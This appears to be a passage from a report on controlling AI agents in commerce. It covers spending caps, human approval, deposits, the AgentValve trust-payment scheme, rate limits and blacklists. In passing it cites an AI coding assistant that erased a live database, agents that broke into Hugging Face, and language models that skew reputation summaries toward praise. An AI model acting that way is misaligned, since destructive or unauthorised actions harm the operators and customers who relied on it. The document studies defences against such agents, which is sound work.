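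A spending cap works the same way whether an agent is malicious, faulty or hijacked. *Why Trust is the Ultimate Currency in Agentic Commerce* (Lobo, 2025) describes how a Visa customer could tell an agent to buy a pair of shoes for no more than $100, and Visa's network would check the purchase against that limit. This would stop an agent from ordering forty pairs at once, but it might not stop forty separate orders at $90 each, which would total $3,600, so the customer also needs a cap on total spending.

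Even with a cap for each user, total losses can be enormous. An attacker who hijacked an agent with two million users could spend $200 million without exceeding anyone's $100 limit. A payment company can see purchases that no single shop or customer can, so it could reduce this risk by also capping the agent's total spending across all users.

*Human approval* is better suited to large or irreversible actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates over several days, a manager corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. Asking the manager to confirm the final deal would have prevented this.

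People can't review everything an agent does, though. If an agent asked for approval 1,000 times a day and each request took 30 seconds to read, a reviewer would spend more than eight hours a day on them and would probably start approving them without reading them. Operators therefore need to reserve approval requests for actions that could do serious harm.

A *cancellation window* gives the manager another chance to stop the purchase before the supplier ships the servers. It is almost useless against a data leak, because the recipient may already have copied the data. Reid and colleagues suggest giving the agent placeholders such as "customer ID" instead of the real data. Separate software would fill in the real details only for an authorised recipient.

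*Deposits* can compensate victims as well as discourage theft. Someone must still decide whether misconduct took place, but not whether the agent is generally trustworthy. Their main drawback is the cost to honest operators. Few students could afford the $7,550 deposit in the earlier example based on the model by Gatta and colleagues.

A deposit can also protect customers less than they expect. Suppose an agent with a $10,000 deposit takes $1,000 from each of 100 customers at the same time. Each customer might think the deposit covers their loss ten times over, but together they lose $100,000. The system therefore has to count all of an agent's unfinished transactions against the same deposit. AgentValve, the payment system proposed by Zhang and colleagues, applies this principle to trust instead of deposits.

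### How AgentValve limits what fake identities can take

AgentValve addresses the danger of letting highly rated agents handle more money. Faking a high rating costs far less than most agents earn. On the Base blockchain, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent had received about 70 cents in payments, which was 259 times the typical cost of pushing a rating above 90 out of 100.

In AgentValve, trust is an amount of money that one agent is willing to risk on another. A purchase works as follows:

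1. The buyer looks for a chain of trusted agents that leads to the seller. Every link must have enough unused trust to cover the price, though a buyer can split a payment across several chains.
2. The system sends the payment and reserves that amount of trust on each link, so no other payment can rely on it.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the reserved trust and increases the buyer's direct trust in the seller by the price paid. If the buyer reports a failure, the reserved trust is gone for good. If the buyer doesn't respond by the deadline, the system releases the trust without adding any.

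Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any time *t*,

*F*(*t*) ≤ *C*(*t*),

where *F*(*t*) is the most that honest agents could lose on unresolved payments and any further payments that the system would allow at that moment. *C*(*t*) is the total trust that honest agents have extended to dishonest ones.

Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest seller up to $10. The seller creates 10,000 fake identities and gives each $1,000 of trust. Any payment from an honest buyer to a fake must still pass through one of the two $10 links, so honest agents can risk at most $20. In tests of systems that added up everyone's ratings, losses grew in proportion to the number of fakes. With the same starting limit, 10,000 fakes would have put $200,000 at risk.

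The guarantee limits how much the seller can steal at any one moment, but the total can grow over time. If both victims report the theft, the $20 of trust disappears. If they don't notice before the deadline, the system restores that trust and the seller can steal another $20. After five unnoticed rounds, the seller would have taken $100. It could also do $5 of honest work for one of the buyers, raising the total trust in it from $20 to $25, and then start stealing.

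The guarantee requires a secure blockchain and honest "trust roots", the agents that supply the network's first trust. A new seller can buy initial trust from a trust root for a non-refundable fee of the same amount. A thief who paid $20 for $20 of trust would only break even after one reported theft, so repeatedly resetting its identity would not be profitable. But an honest newcomer would also have to pay $20 before making its first sale.

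AgentValve can also block honest trade. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a network of 1,055 participants built from Ethereum transactions in 2026. Even with generous settings, only half of the test payments went through, mainly because there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller. Nearly all went through in larger simulated networks with more connections. The system is promising for an established market but could block many honest payments in a new one. It also protects only payments, so it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

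### Responses between full access and exclusion

A service that catches an agent misbehaving can limit what it does instead of blocking it. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that agents acting for people should generally face limits on how fast they can make requests, rather than blanket blocks. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* gives an example of a website that lets an agent click "Post" at most ten times an hour. A published rule like this works only if the agent cooperates, but the website can also enforce a limit on its own servers if it can recognise the agent.

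| Response | When it is suitable | What it may fail to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A first minor breach, such as ignoring the delay a site requested between visits | An operator who ignores the warning |
| Rate limit | Spam or excessive requests | One very harmful action |
| Suspension | Credible evidence of serious harm that could continue quickly | The same operator's agents under other names |
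| Listing | Misconduct confirmed by logs or a repeatable test | A later identity reset |

Rate limits are particularly effective against harm that depends on volume. Cutting an agent from five actions a second to ten an hour reduces its activity by a factor of 1,800. That would make a spamming agent almost harmless, but it wouldn't stop an agent with access to a company's bank account from emptying the account in a single action.

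A service shouldn't have to try every response in order. It should immediately suspend an agent that appears to be stealing, while an agent that visits a site too often may never need more than a warning. The service should keep earlier warnings on the operator's record where it can. If it keeps them only under the agent's name, the operator can erase them by giving the agent a new identity.

### A disaster caused by an agent with a clean record

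A good record is weak evidence that an agent will not cause a rare disaster. An agent that fails seriously once in every 3,300 tasks on average still has about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a serious failure. If each failure cost $50 million, the average loss would be about $15,000 per task.

Most of the measures would do little to prevent such a failure. The agent would not be on a blacklist and might well pass an approval test. A rate limit would allow the one harmful action, a suspension would come too late, and no ordinary operator could afford a $50 million deposit. The best protection is to deny the agent the access it would need to cause the disaster, or to have a person who understands the action approve it first. For example, Replit's coding assistant could not have erased a live database if it had been given access only to a copy.

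Agents can also cause harm collectively. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as energy retail, in which many customers' agents switch to the same supplier after a small price cut. The supplier responds by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next supplier. No agent has done anything that would justify blacklisting it, and each may have stayed within its spending cap. Short delays before each switch would slow the cycle, and a market-wide pause could stop it.

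### Why keep a blacklist as well?

Limiting what an agent can do reduces how much it can take from each service, but a blacklist can also stop it from moving on to others. An agent limited to stealing $100 per shop could still take $1 million from 10,000 shops. If a list keeper confirmed the theft after 50 shops had been robbed and warned the rest, the loss would be $5,000. The warning works only while the thief keeps the same identity, but good limits on newcomers would make a new identity much less useful to it.

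A blacklist also preserves information that an average rating can hide. One theft barely changes the average of an agent with hundreds of good reviews. Reid and colleagues warn that when language models summarise agents' reputations, they tend to give praise too much weight and criticism too little. They want reputation systems to encourage negative reports and resist fake identities, and found no system in use that did both. A list of confirmed misconduct would not prevent fake identities, but it would keep serious offences visible.

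Good limits weaken the case for listing any particular agent. In the earlier example of the payment agent, the list keeper had to be at least 75% sure before listing it permanently. If spending caps had reduced the possible theft from $200,000 to $20,000, the list keeper would have to be about 97% sure.

The list keeper can be even less sure if a listing has milder consequences. Suppose services tightened a listed agent's limits instead of refusing it, and that this cost an honest operator $30,000 while still preventing $15,000 of theft. The list keeper would then need to be only 67% sure. Services that already have good limits should therefore respond to most listings by tightening those limits, and refuse an agent completely only when even limited access could do serious harm.
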